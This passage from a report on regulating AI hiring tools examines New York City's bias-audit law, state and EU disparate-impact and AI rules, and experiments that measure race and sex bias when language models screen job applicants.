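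At least ten business days before using the tool, an employer must tell candidates who live in the city that it will be used and which qualifications and characteristics it will assess. NYU Langone Health objected to the waiting period while the city was drafting its rules. It had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 positions in a year and said any delay would prolong its staff shortages. But the final rules let an employer post one general notice on its careers page, so the employer has to wait only once. The notice must explain how to request an alternative selection process, although the employer doesn't have to provide one.

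The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Every day of use without an audit is a separate violation, so Wright and colleagues put the maximum at $547,500 a year. Failing to notify a candidate is also a separate violation. If the city counted one violation per candidate, an employer that failed to notify 10,000 applicants could owe about $5 million, but the law doesn't clearly allow that count.

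These duties fall on the employer. The vendor may arrange an audit for its customers, and many do, but the city does not hold the vendor responsible if nobody audits the tool.

### The audit calculation

If a tool selects people or sorts them into categories, the auditor calculates the share of each group that the tool selects or assigns to each category. If the tool scores people, the auditor finds the median score of all applicants and calculates the share of each group that scores above it, which the rules call the scoring rate. The auditor then uses these rates to calculate impact ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two.

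In one of the city's worked examples, a tool scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". Three of the 12 Asian women (25%) score above the median, compared with 75% of Hispanic men, so the impact ratio for Asian women is 0.33. With so few people in the group, one more high score would raise the ratio to 0.44. The rule exempts groups that make up less than 2% of the data, but in a sample this size that covers only groups of three or fewer.

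The median is a poor substitute for the cutoff an employer uses. If two groups of equal size have scores that follow bell curves with the same spread and averages half a standard deviation apart, the overall median lies midway between the two averages. About 59.9% of the higher-scoring group and 40.1% of the lower-scoring group are above it, so the audit reports a ratio of 0.67. But if the employer interviews only the top tenth of applicants, it advances 14.2% of the higher-scoring group and 5.8% of the lower-scoring group, a ratio of 0.41.

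That audit would at least prompt questions, but a smaller difference is easier to miss. If the groups' average scores are 0.28 standard deviations apart, the audit reports an impact ratio of 0.80, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. But the employer that interviews the top tenth of applicants would have a ratio of about 0.61.

The audit can miss a gap entirely. Suppose both groups have the same average, but one group's scores are only 70% as spread out as the other's. Half of each group scores above the median, so the audit reports a ratio of 1.0. Among the top tenth of applicants, the ratio is 0.44, because few people in the less spread-out group have very high scores. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, criticised both the median measure and the city's earlier proposal to compare average scores, because neither captures differences across the whole range of scores.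 Their employer, Holistic AI, sells bias audits. The fix they want would take almost no extra work, since an auditor who already has the scores could report the ratio for the top half, the top quarter and the top tenth.

When a tool selects people, its measured selection rate could also reflect a recruiter's choices, because the city's example counts the 40 of 100 Hispanic women who get an interview "after use of" the tool. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, note that the rules do not specify whether the audit should cover the tool alone or the whole process around it. Liz O'Sullivan of the audit firm Parity had warned about this in a comment on the first draft of the rules, published on the department's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2022) page. She wrote that a hiring manager who favours diversity could cancel out the effect of a highly discriminatory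 algorithm, and the audit would not reveal the discrimination.

### What the law does not require

An employer may keep using a tool whatever the audit finds. The city sets no minimum ratio and, according to its FAQ, the law requires no particular action after a bad result, though other discrimination laws still apply. The employer in the "culture fit" example could therefore publish its ratio of 0.33 and keep screening people with the tool without violating Local Law 144.

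The law also doesn't require anyone to show that "culture fit" is relevant to the job. It doesn't mention validation, so a useless tool could get an excellent audit. Other firms could lawfully audit tools of this kind, though O'Sullivan wrote that vendors had approached Parity with them and that Parity refused to audit them.

Audits must cover sex, race and ethnicity. The law describes these categories as a minimum, but Gerchick and colleagues found that nearly every published audit covered only them. Age and disability are the most serious omissions. Derek Mobley's age claim has advanced further than his other claims against Workday, yet an employer could comply fully with Local Law 144 without anyone comparing its older applicants with younger ones.

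The audit an employer posts may also be based on little or none of its own data. An employer that has never used the tool can rely entirely on other employers' data, and one that has used it can rely on pooled data as long as it contributes its own, however small its share. The pool can mix different kinds of job, which may hide a gap between groups in one of them.

An auditor may use test data when there isn't enough real data for a "statistically significant" audit. The department has not defined statistical significance or set any standards for test data, beyond requiring the summary to explain its source. Its FAQ refers employers that don't collect demographic data to the same exception, which gives them little reason to start collecting it. The department also forbids auditors to infer a real applicant's race or sex, for example by estimating race from a surname, although they may use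 test data made up of invented applicants whose race they assign.

Gerchick and colleagues found that 75% of audit reports used real data and 16% used test data. They could not identify the type of data used in the rest. In at least one audit, the test data was meaningless because the auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. With 1,000 invented people in each group, random scores will produce a ratio above 0.80 virtually every time, regardless of how the hiring tool behaves.

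### Who counts as an independent auditor

The first draft of the rules would have let a vendor audit its own product, as long as the staff doing the audit had not helped build or use it. After a commenter pointed this out, the final version ruled it out. An auditor can't have helped use, develop or distribute the tool, and during the audit can't work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either.

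These rules deal with the most obvious conflicts of interest, but the employer or vendor still chooses the auditor and pays the fee. The department doesn't approve auditors, so they have no licence to lose. An auditor that reports bad results may, however, lose the client the following year. Almost all of the 2024 reports that Gerchick and colleagues could match with a 2023 report came from the same auditor as the year before, so repeat business matters. That is weak evidence of favouritism, since a good auditor would also keep its clients. It is more worrying that one auditor declared whether tools had "passed" its standards even when most applicants' demographic data was missing. The researchers found no published audit in which it had failed a tool.

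Independence can also make the audit harder. The law gives auditors no right to demand data, and Groves and colleagues found that auditors had great difficulty getting it from employers and vendors. Often the vendor has the scores and the employer has any data on applicants' race and sex. One vendor told the department in 2022 that employers often declined to share demographic data because it was sensitive.

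The people Groves and colleagues interviewed disagreed widely about who was a legitimate auditor. The researchers identified four roles that auditors played, each involving different services. Some of these services could help a client reduce a gap between groups, but the law requires only the report.

### How many employers published audits

To test the law from a job seeker's position, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell students search for audits and notices from 391 employers between 24 October and 9 November 2023. The researchers drew the employers at random from a list mostly of companies that had recently hired Cornell graduates, so the sample leans toward professional jobs. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer but did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers sent by email.

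| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both a bias audit and a transparency notice. The search was tedious even for trained students, who clicked through an average of 19 pages looking for audits. None of the reports explained its results well enough to help someone decide whether to apply.

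Gerchick and colleagues did a longer search, covering every audit published by early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, and found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 had a successor in 2024, although the law requires a new audit each year for a tool still in use. For 86% of the audits, they could not find the date when the employer first used the tool, which the rules require employers to post. Several employers that used HireVue's products posted results that seemed to come from the same analysis, possibly because their auditor had pooled the data.

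The two studies' results differ mostly because one counts impact ratios and the other counts audits. Wright and colleagues found that only nine of 386 ratios (2.3%) were below 0.80, while Gerchick and colleagues found at least one such ratio in 53% of audits. A full audit contains about 23 ratios, so if 2.3% of ratios were low and they were scattered at random, roughly 40% of audits would contain at least one.

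Published audits probably show better results than unpublished ones. Several auditors told the researchers that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Some auditors also said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, have impact ratios below four-fifths (0.80). Wright and colleagues found that one employer had taken down an audit with ratios below that threshold for two groups, though the employer may have removed it because it stopped using the tool.

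An employer has a reason to withhold a bad audit. Publishing it gives rejected applicants evidence for a Title VII claim, and neither the city nor the federal government protects employers that publish in good faith. Wright and colleagues suggest that some lawyers may consider breaking the city's law less risky than publishing. The fine has a known range, while the cost of a discrimination suit could be much higher.

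### What the city enforced

The department relies mainly on complaints, which suits this law badly. An applicant who received no notice may not know that the employer used a tool, yet the department asks complainants for the tool's name and type.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's information line, and 75% of the calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). One operator told the caller to complain to the employer supposedly breaking the law. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it would receive little such evidence from 311 if most complaint calls never reached it.

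The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. When the Comptroller's staff examined the same companies, they found at least 17 potential violations. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that these potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, though it could have.

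Both reviews covered only companies that Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had already identified as having published audits. They therefore left out employers that should have published an audit and didn't, which are harder to catch than employers that post flawed ones.

The city accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to fix its complaint process, review audits more carefully and check whether companies renew them each year. But it declined to study why so few people complain, to create a process for finding violations without complaints, or to fully investigate the 17 potential violations. As a result, nobody has established how many of the 17 were actual violations. DLA Piper expects stricter enforcement, and Timko and Schmidt, whose firm DCI Consulting sells these audits, tell employers to prepare for it. The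 city's refusals suggest that an employer with nothing on its website still faces little risk of enforcement.

Limited money and expertise are part of the problem. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), she told the City Council that her department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to make up for that. She described its approach as "education-first".

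The city does not appear to have changed the rules since. In July 2026, its rules website still listed the department's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, effective from July 2023, as the adopted version. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), published that August, describes no amendment. However, the New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how these tools affect employees.

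### Why there are so few audits

If an outsider can't find an employer's audit, the employer may be breaking the law, or it may have decided that the law doesn't apply, because the definition lets it make that choice. It might also use no such tool, be waiting for an auditor or have posted its audit somewhere obscure. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance".

The best direct evidence supports the second explanation. When the researchers contacted the employers in their sample, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. This group is small and self-selected, and an employer that knew it was breaking the law would be unlikely to reply. But the answer fits what employers' lawyers advised and auditors reported. One employer published an audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that its tool was exempt.

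There is also clear evidence of non-compliance, including the clients who paid for audits but did not post them, the missing dates and the Comptroller's 17 findings. But most of it concerns employers that had already accepted that the law might apply to them. The definition probably accounts for more of the missing audits than weak enforcement does, though weak enforcement explains why covered employers comply so unevenly. Nobody can measure either effect without employers' internal records.

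Some employers have also avoided the law by giving up the tools. One company told Wright and colleagues that it used them elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) describes more employers pulling back from the tools. Whether this helps applicants depends on what replaced the software. A recruiter skimming résumés may be just as biased, and the law doesn't require audits of human screening.

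### An auditing trade and a public record

Hilke Schellmann, a journalist who wrote a book on hiring algorithms, told SHRM that the law was "absolutely toothless". Its defenders can answer that it created a market for auditing hiring tools and public statistics on how those tools treat different groups, both of which barely existed before.

The audit market is small. Gerchick and colleagues counted 11 auditors, three of which produced more than half of the reports. The work is also becoming routine. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) describes software that their firm, Eticas, built to automate the city's calculations. Cheaper audits are welcome, but O'Sullivan warned in 2022 that a narrow legal minimum would make clients less willing to pay for a thorough examination. Almost no audits cover age, which suggests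 that she was right.

The public record has been more useful to researchers than to job seekers. Gerchick and colleagues combined the results into an open dataset, which let them detect random test data, duplicated results and inconsistent calculations. The Comptroller also used the published lists to check the city's work, and would not have had them if employers had filed their audits privately. Job seekers, whom the law was supposed to inform, can rarely find an audit, and those who do may learn only that a tool once had a ratio of 0.91 across an unknown mix of companies and jobs.

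Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers register an audit with the enforcing agency before using a covered tool, and that the agency publish all audits in one place. This would make audits easier to find but would not reach employers that consider themselves exempt. The city could also require any employer that scores or ranks applicants with software to file a short statement explaining why it needs no audit. An inspector could then compare the employer's stated weights with its hiring records, which would show whether people with low scores ever got an interview.

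## State and European rules that make testing a duty or a defence

New York City requires employers to publish one calculation, but many decide the requirement doesn't apply to them. Four states have written liability for discriminatory effects into their own law, so employers there need evidence about their tools even though the EEOC has stopped asking for it. California and Connecticut let courts consider how well an employer tested. Colorado and the European Union have adopted duties specific to AI, but as of December 2026 neither set applied to résumé rankers yet.

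### Four states that preserve disparate impact

Federal officials can stop enforcing the federal ban on disparate impact, but they do not control state law. *More States Uphold Disparate Impact Theory Despite Federal Opposition* (Allen and Timko) lists California, New York, New Jersey and Illinois as states that recently wrote the doctrine into their rules. New York's amendment, which took effect on 19 December 2025, lets a claimant prove discrimination by "a practice's discriminatory effect", whatever the employer intended.

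Some of this began before the federal retreat. The New Jersey Division on Civil Rights proposed its rules in June 2024, and Illinois completed its law that August, according to LegiScan's *IL HB3773*. The EEOC's AI guidance was still online then.

New Jersey's version is the most detailed about hiring software. The New Jersey Division on Civil Rights' *Rules Pertaining to Disparate Impact Discrimination* (2025) took effect on 15 December 2025 and keep the three steps of a federal claim. Morgan Lewis' *New Jersey Codifies Existing Disparate-Impact Rules* (2025) describes them as largely restating the state supreme court's existing test. To count as job related, a practice must have a demonstrable relationship to successful performance and measure the person's fitness for the specific job. This standard is far stricter than the OLC opinion's, which a plausible connection would satisfy.

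New Jersey's rules also incorporate the 1978 Uniform Guidelines and apply them to every trait the state protects, including age, disability and religion. The guidelines should therefore stay in New Jersey law even if the EEOC rescinds them, as it plans to. California's rules adopt the guidelines too.

Suppose a résumé ranker advances 36% of men and 34% of women, but 40% of applicants under 40 and 28% of those 40 or older. A New York City audit could report the ratio of 0.94 for women and omit the ratio of 0.70 for older applicants. In New Jersey, the 0.70 ratio is evidence of adverse impact, and the employer must show that the ranker is job related. New Jersey's rules expressly protect applicants, so older applicants there avoid the dispute over whether the federal age law protects them.

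New Jersey also lets people challenge a practice that will "predictably" have a disparate impact. If an employer tries the ranker on last year's applications, sees the ratio of 0.70 and announces that it will start using the tool in March, someone can bring a complaint before March, but not while the employer is still debating internally whether to use it. Testing is therefore safest before the employer commits to a purchase, although a claimant might later obtain the results.

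Under the rules, using a tool without adequate testing beforehand "may have a disparate impact". A claimant still has to produce empirical evidence of a gap, so a lack of testing is not a violation by itself, but the state's investigators are likely to ask about testing. One example in the rules is software that infers personality from faces in video interviews. If the vendor tested it mostly on white people without disabilities, it may give lower scores to people with darker skin or people who cannot make certain expressions.

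An employer must take reasonable steps to ensure that a vendor's product complies, but the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor points out that those steps do not protect an employer whose tool turns out to discriminate. Boudjalis (2026) reports in *New Jersey Disparate Impact Rules* that the state's March 2026 guidance also holds employers responsible regardless of who built the tool. Selection rates for each group would therefore be much more useful to an employer than a vendor's written promise that its product is fair.

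New Jersey's rules on less discriminatory alternatives are easier on employers than on landlords. A landlord has to show that no such alternative exists, and can do so by explaining which options it considered and why it chose one. Black and her colleagues wanted courts to expect something similar of employers, but New Jersey leaves it to the job applicant to find an alternative. That alternative only has to achieve the employer's interest, and Allen and Timko write that it need not be equally effective. A claimant who proposed a model with a validity of 0.29 in place of one with 0.30 would therefore have a much better chance than under a rule that required equal effectiveness.

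### California's use of testing as evidence

California's rules on automated decisions took effect on 1 October 2025 (California Civil Rights Council, *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination*, 2025). They apply to employers with at least five employees and to any computer process that makes a hiring decision or helps a person make one. They still apply if the employer gives the score slightly less weight than a recruiter's rating, which might be enough to avoid New York City's rules.

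Section 11009(f) of the California Civil Rights Council's *Final Unmodified Text of Proposed Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems* (2025) makes anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant to a discrimination claim and to any defence. A court can consider the "quality, efficacy, recency, and scope" of the testing, the results, and what the employer did about them.

Bloomberg Government's *California AI Job Bias Rules Carry ‘Backdoor’ Mandate for Audits* describes the effect in its title. The rules do not require testing, but a claimant can point out that an employer never tested. If the employer did test, she can challenge the test on any item on the list. If it checked the ranker for race and sex but not age, the test was too narrow. If it tested in 2024 and the vendor replaced the model in 2025, the test is out of date. If it found the ratio of 0.70 and changed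 nothing, its own report may be her strongest evidence.

Allen and Timko go too far in calling testing an "affirmative defense" in California. An affirmative defence can defeat a claim even when the claimant has proved her case. Section 11017(e) allows a tool with an adverse impact only if the employer shows that it is job related and consistent with business necessity, and a bias test cannot show that. Testing can help an employer argue that the tool has no adverse impact, or that any impact was unintended. If the tool does have an adverse impact, the employer still needs a validation study.

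The rule also makes it harder to decide whether to keep a test confidential, as Workday did in *Mobley*. An employer that claims privilege may have no evidence to offer when the applicant argues that the employer made no effort.

Employers must keep their records for four years, up from two. These include the scores and other data the system used or produced, and any data used to customise it for that employer. Employers must also keep data on each applicant's race, sex and national origin, separately from the application. These records give a claimant's expert the data needed to calculate an impact ratio, though the rules do not require employers to calculate one. The required data does not include age, so an expert might have to estimate it from graduation years.

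California also requires employers with 100 or more employees to prepare a yearly workforce report and lets them substitute the federal one. If the federal reports end, these employers will have to prepare the state report.

The rules adopt much the same agent theory as Judge Lin, so a vendor that screens applicants for an employer counts as an employer itself, even if software does the screening. A business paid to find applicants is an employment agency, which could cover a feature such as Workday's Fetch. The liability of a company that supplies only the underlying model is less clear. The council left the extent of AI developers' liability to the legislature, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Hiring Bias Rules Adopted By California Civil Rights Board* (2025).

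### Illinois and Connecticut name AI in their discrimination laws

Illinois House Bill 3773, now Public Act 103-0804, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It bars employers from using AI that "has the effect of" subjecting people to discrimination in recruitment, hiring or promotion, and from using zip codes as a proxy for a protected class, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status of HB 3773*. Employers must also give notice that they are using AI. The law covers almost any employer with at least one employee in Illinois for 20 weeks of the year, according to Ogletree Deakins, and has no exemptions for particular kinds of AI.

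The ban does not mention testing, business necessity or alternatives. Allen and Timko report that the state's Human Rights Commission treats it as a disparate-impact rule. If so, an employer should be able to defend a tool by showing that it is job related, but the word "effect" alone does not settle that. Until a court rules, employers in Illinois have a strong reason to measure gaps but are less certain what would justify them.

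The zip code rule is harder to apply when an employer ranks applicants by commuting distance because people who live nearby tend to stay longer. That employer is using location to predict turnover, which is arguably different from using it as a stand-in for race. But in a segregated city the ranking could still exclude far more Black applicants than white ones, and the ban on discriminatory effects would apply. The employer could measure this effect by running the ranking with and without addresses.

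Connecticut enacted Senate Bill 5, now Public Act 26-15, on 27 May 2026, according to Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill into Law* (2026). The law does not require audits. A separate proposal, Senate Bill 435, would have required regular independent bias audits, according to LegiPlex's *Connecticut Senate Bill SB00435* (2026).

Since 1 October 2026, an employer accused of discrimination in Connecticut has not been able to use its reliance on an automated tool as a defence. Section 13 of the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) also lets a court or the state's human rights commission consider anti-bias testing. The wording is almost the same as California's, but only California's expressly makes a lack of testing relevant. A claimant in Connecticut can still argue that an employer should have tested, but with less support from the statute.

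From October 2027, employers in Connecticut must also tell applicants in writing, before a decision, which tool they are using, what it is for and what personal data it will assess. The vendor must give employers the information they need for this notice, and can agree by contract to take over the duty to provide it. These duties do not require the employer or the vendor to find out whether the tool works.

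### Colorado's repeal of its first AI act

Colorado's 2024 act, Senate Bill 24-205, would have made testing much harder to avoid by requiring users of high-risk AI to take steps to prevent discrimination, including risk-management programmes and impact assessments. The state postponed the act's start from February to June 2026. On 27 April, a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). On 14 May, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, Senate Bill 26-189 (Constangy, *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*, 2026).

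The new act applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) describes a shift from managing risk to disclosure and consumer rights. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, a vendor must tell employers what its tool is for, what kinds of data trained it, its known limitations and how people should monitor it. The vendor must also notify them of significant updates. Lawyers elsewhere advise employers to negotiate for notice of updates (Constangy, *Disparate impact liability*). An employer with a validation study needs that notice to know when the study may no longer describe the product.

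The disclosure duty is weak because it covers what is "known" and the act sets no minimum amount of testing. A vendor that tests its ranker and finds that older applicants score lower probably has to disclose this, so its document may look worse than that of a careless vendor that never tested and has nothing to disclose.

The employer must tell applicants that it uses the tool. Within 30 days of rejecting someone, it must describe the tool's role in plain language and explain how to correct wrong data and request human review. The reviewer must have authority to change the decision and must not "default to the system output". If an employer rejects 10,000 people, 5% ask for a review, and each review takes 15 minutes, the reviews take 125 hours of staff time. The employer has to provide reviews only where they are "commercially reasonable", a standard that is easy to dispute.

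Reviews could also produce evidence about the ranker. If reviewers overturn 30% of the rejections they examine, the employer should doubt the scores. But people who request a review are not a random sample, and the act does not require the employer to count reversals.

Two of the act's exclusions matter for language models. The act doesn't cover a tool that only summarises or organises applications for a person, as long as it produces no score, ranking or other inference that materially influences the hiring decision. But a summary that leaves out an applicant's most relevant job can hurt her as much as a low score. The act also excludes a general chatbot if nobody markets, configures or intends it for such decisions and its usage policy forbids using it for them. A recruiter who instructs that chatbot to rank applicants probably loses the exclusion. The chatbot's maker will usually owe the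 recruiter no documentation, because it never sold the chatbot for that purpose.

Of the act's provisions, the liability rules are the most likely to encourage testing, because they give the vendor and the employer each a reason to test the part it controls. State discrimination law still applies, and a court must divide fault between the two according to what each did. The vendor is liable only if the employer used the tool as intended or advertised and the tool materially influenced the decision. If a court awarded $1 million and found the vendor 70% at fault for its model and the employer 30% at fault for its cutoff, the vendor would owe $700,000 and could not use a contract to make the employer pay that share.

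The disclosure duties have weaker enforcement. Only the attorney general can enforce them, and he must usually first give a company 60 days to fix a violation. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the first year and assumed the work would take two-fifths of one employee's time.

### The European Union's duties before sale

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, comes closest to requiring a hiring tool to pass tests before anyone uses it. It classes software that filters applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Monitaur, which sells AI governance software, describes a 16-month delay to 2 December 2027. Such a tool already on the market before that date is exempt until its design changes significantly, which may happen soon for a product built on language models.

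The Act places most of the duties on the vendor, which it calls the "provider". These duties cover four matters that an American employer would recognise from a disparate-impact case, but the Act requires something different on each.

- **Risk management.** The vendor must identify foreseeable risks to people's rights, reduce them, and test the system before sale against measures and thresholds it has set in advance. An American employer needs its evidence only once someone makes a claim.
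- **Data governance.** The vendor must examine its training and test data for biases likely to cause unlawful discrimination. It may process sensitive data such as ethnicity if that is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. A disparate-impact claim starts instead with the results among real applicants.
- **Human oversight.** The vendor must design the system so that a person can understand its limits and override it, and the employer must assign someone competent to do so. Under Title VII, a recruiter's involvement does not excuse an unjustified gap.
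- **Accuracy.** The vendor must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and declare how it measured it. A validation study has to connect scores to the job.

The last difference could matter most, because a vendor could report as accuracy that its ranker agrees with experienced recruiters 85% of the time, although such agreement does not show that the scores predict job performance. The Act requires neither a correlation with job performance nor a minimum impact ratio.

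The vendor normally assesses its own hiring system, without needing an outside body's approval. A private employer must follow the vendor's instructions, monitor the system, keep the logs under its control for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using the system. It must also ensure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative. EU equality law separately bans indirect discrimination, which resembles disparate impact, so passing the vendor's own tests would not make an unjustified gap between groups lawful.

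### One ranker under all the rules

Suppose an employer uses the ranker described above in all six places. The ranker's ratio is 0.94 for women and 0.70 for older applicants. The table includes duties that have not yet taken effect and the evidence either company would need if an applicant sued.

| Place | What the employer needs | What the vendor needs |
|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | Proof that the ranker is job related, and a record of its checks on the vendor | Test results its customers can use |
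| California | The same proof, recent tests that include age, and four years of data | The same evidence and records if it acts as the employer's agent |
| Illinois | A notice, and evidence about the tool's effects | No separate duty in the AI provision |
| Connecticut | Any test results it wants considered; written notices from October 2027 | Information for those notices |
| Colorado, from January 2027 | Notices, explanations, human review and three years of records | Documentation, update notices and three years of records |
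| EU, from December 2027 | Monitoring, oversight, logs and notices | Risk management, bias checks, accuracy tests and technical documentation |

An employer could reuse much of this work. A validation study that covers age would serve in New Jersey and California and help in Illinois. The vendor could use its European test file for its Colorado documentation, and the same file could give American employers evidence they now struggle to obtain. But the file might not cover how the ranker performs for warehouse applicants in Newark, and a European vendor may have tested for ethnic groups other than those American law uses.

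Notices are much harder to reuse as evidence. An employer could send every notice that Connecticut and Colorado require without discovering the ratio of 0.70. Colorado expressly provides that complying with its AI act is no defence to a claim under another law.

### Federal attempts to override the states

The federal government has tried to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. The order cannot itself cancel a state statute. That takes an act of Congress or a court ruling that the statute conflicts with federal law or the Constitution.

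The order singled out Colorado's 2024 act, claiming that it might force AI models to produce false results to avoid affecting protected groups differently. This objection is weak for hiring. The act defined algorithmic discrimination as *unlawful* differential treatment or impact, so an employer with good evidence that its scores predicted performance would have had a defence. A résumé score is also a prediction about a person's work, so nobody can know whether it is true without checking it against that work.

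Still, Colorado was under considerable pressure. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* describes industry criticism, the federal lawsuit and the executive order, and reports that the attorney general agreed not to enforce the 2024 act while its replacement was pending. The replacement dropped the duties most likely to make companies test, but the sources do not establish how much each kind of pressure contributed to that change.

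General discrimination laws are harder to preempt. New Jersey's rules apply to paper exams as well as language models, so a federal law that preempted only state AI regulation might leave most of them in force. Title VII also preserves state discrimination laws unless they require or permit something that Title VII forbids.

That exception could become important if courts accept the OLC opinion's view of discrimination. A New Jersey employer that switched models to avoid liability for refusing a less discriminatory alternative could then argue that state law required what Title VII prohibits. The argument would give little help to the employer in the example, whose ranker disadvantages older applicants, because Title VII does not cover age.

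## What experiments find when language models screen applicants

California and Connecticut let courts consider how an employer tested its software, but neither state prescribes a particular test. Researchers who study language models mostly use the counterfactual test, in which they change only a signal of race, sex or age in an application and compare the tool's outputs. This test can detect unequal treatment that an impact ratio misses, but a tool can pass it and still exclude one group far more than another.

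### Changing only the name

Economists developed the method to study human recruiters. In 2004 Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported on an experiment in which they sent invented résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with typically White names received 50% more callbacks than those with typically Black names, as Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) recount in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*

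An impact ratio compares selection rates among real applicants, who differ in education, experience and much else. A counterfactual test holds all of that constant and changes only a signal of group membership, such as the name, so the two measures can give different results. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job that requires a licence, which 50 of the men and 60 of the women have. One tool ignores names and advances anyone with an unbroken work history, which 50 men and 30 women have. Its impact ratio for women is 0.6, even though changing the names would not affect its decisions. Another tool advances licence holders, but rejects ten licensed women whom it would have advanced under men's names. It advances 50 men and 50 women, which gives an impact ratio of 1.0, and only the counterfactual test would detect the ten rejections.

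| Tool | Men advanced | Women advanced | Impact ratio | Women rejected because of their names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work-history filter | 50 | 30 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Licence checker | 50 | 50 | 1.0 | 10 |

The work-history filter passes the counterfactual test but fails the four-fifths rule. The licence checker fails the counterfactual test because it penalises women's names, but it passes the four-fifths rule because the women's better qualifications offset that penalty.

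Employers that want to run both tests may have to build the paired-comparison test themselves. Standard fairness toolkits assume a real population of applicants and do not support paired comparisons, according to *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026).

### Both measures on the same applicants

In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) applied both measures to real applications for teaching jobs at a large Texas school district, which they obtained through a public records request. They kept the 801 applicants who had both a résumé and a recorded interview, and asked GPT-3.5 to rate each one from 1 to 5.

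The impact ratios depended on the cutoff. When only a 5 counted as a pass, Black and Hispanic applicants passed more often than White applicants, and women passed more often than men. With a cutoff of 4, White applicants passed more often than Black and Hispanic applicants, and men and women passed at nearly equal rates. With a cutoff of 3, pass rates differed little by race or sex. The estimates were imprecise, and they could not show whether the model or the applicants' qualifications caused the gaps.

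In one experiment, researchers made eight versions of each application, one for each combination of four racial groups and two sexes. They changed the names, titles and pronouns, and replaced the applicants' colleges with similar Texas universities chosen at random. The eight models they tested generally rated women above men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants above White ones.

*Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025) extended this work to 11 models. According to its *Supplemental Material*, changing only an applicant's apparent race or gender shifted hiring rates by a few percentage points. But when the same models rated the real applications, almost all of them had impact ratios that could raise concerns under the four-fifths rule at some cutoff.

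Hiding the applicants' names and pronouns from GPT-3.5 barely changed its impact ratios. A simple statistical model could still predict race and sex from the redacted text, which retained clues such as past jobs and ways of speaking. An employer that removes names may therefore pass a name-swapping test while barely reducing adverse impact.

### Results from 2023's models to 2026's

Some of the best-known results come from embedding models, which convert text into lists of numbers so that a program can measure how similar two documents are. In 2024 Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington tested three of these models by ranking résumés by their similarity to a job description. The models favoured women's names in only 11.1% of cases, according to *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026). *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues,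 2025) used the same method and found that White candidates made up about 83% of the top-ranked résumés when they competed with Black candidates.

For a 2025 paper in *PNAS Nexus*, Jiafu An and three colleagues had five language models score about 361,000 invented résumés on a 100-point scale. All five scored women higher than equally qualified men, and most scored Black men lower than White men, according to VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025).

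The differences were small. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored Black women 0.38 points above White men and Black men 0.30 points below them. With a pass mark of 80, which about 35% of applicants reached, these gaps would raise Black women's chance of advancing by 1.7 percentage points and lower Black men's by 1.4. If 35% of White men passed, the impact ratio for Black men compared with Black women would be about 0.92. A comparison by race alone would show an even smaller difference, because the two effects largely cancel out.

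Gao and colleagues tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. For each of 6,006 real postings for entry-level jobs, they created four pairs of applicants. The applicants in each pair were identical except that one had a typically Black name and the other a typically White name. Each model answered yes or no to whether each applicant should get a phone interview. The researchers also ran a similar comparison of men's and women's names on 13 of the models.

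| Model | Race gap, percentage points | Sex gap, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.12 in favour of White names | 1.92 in favour of men |
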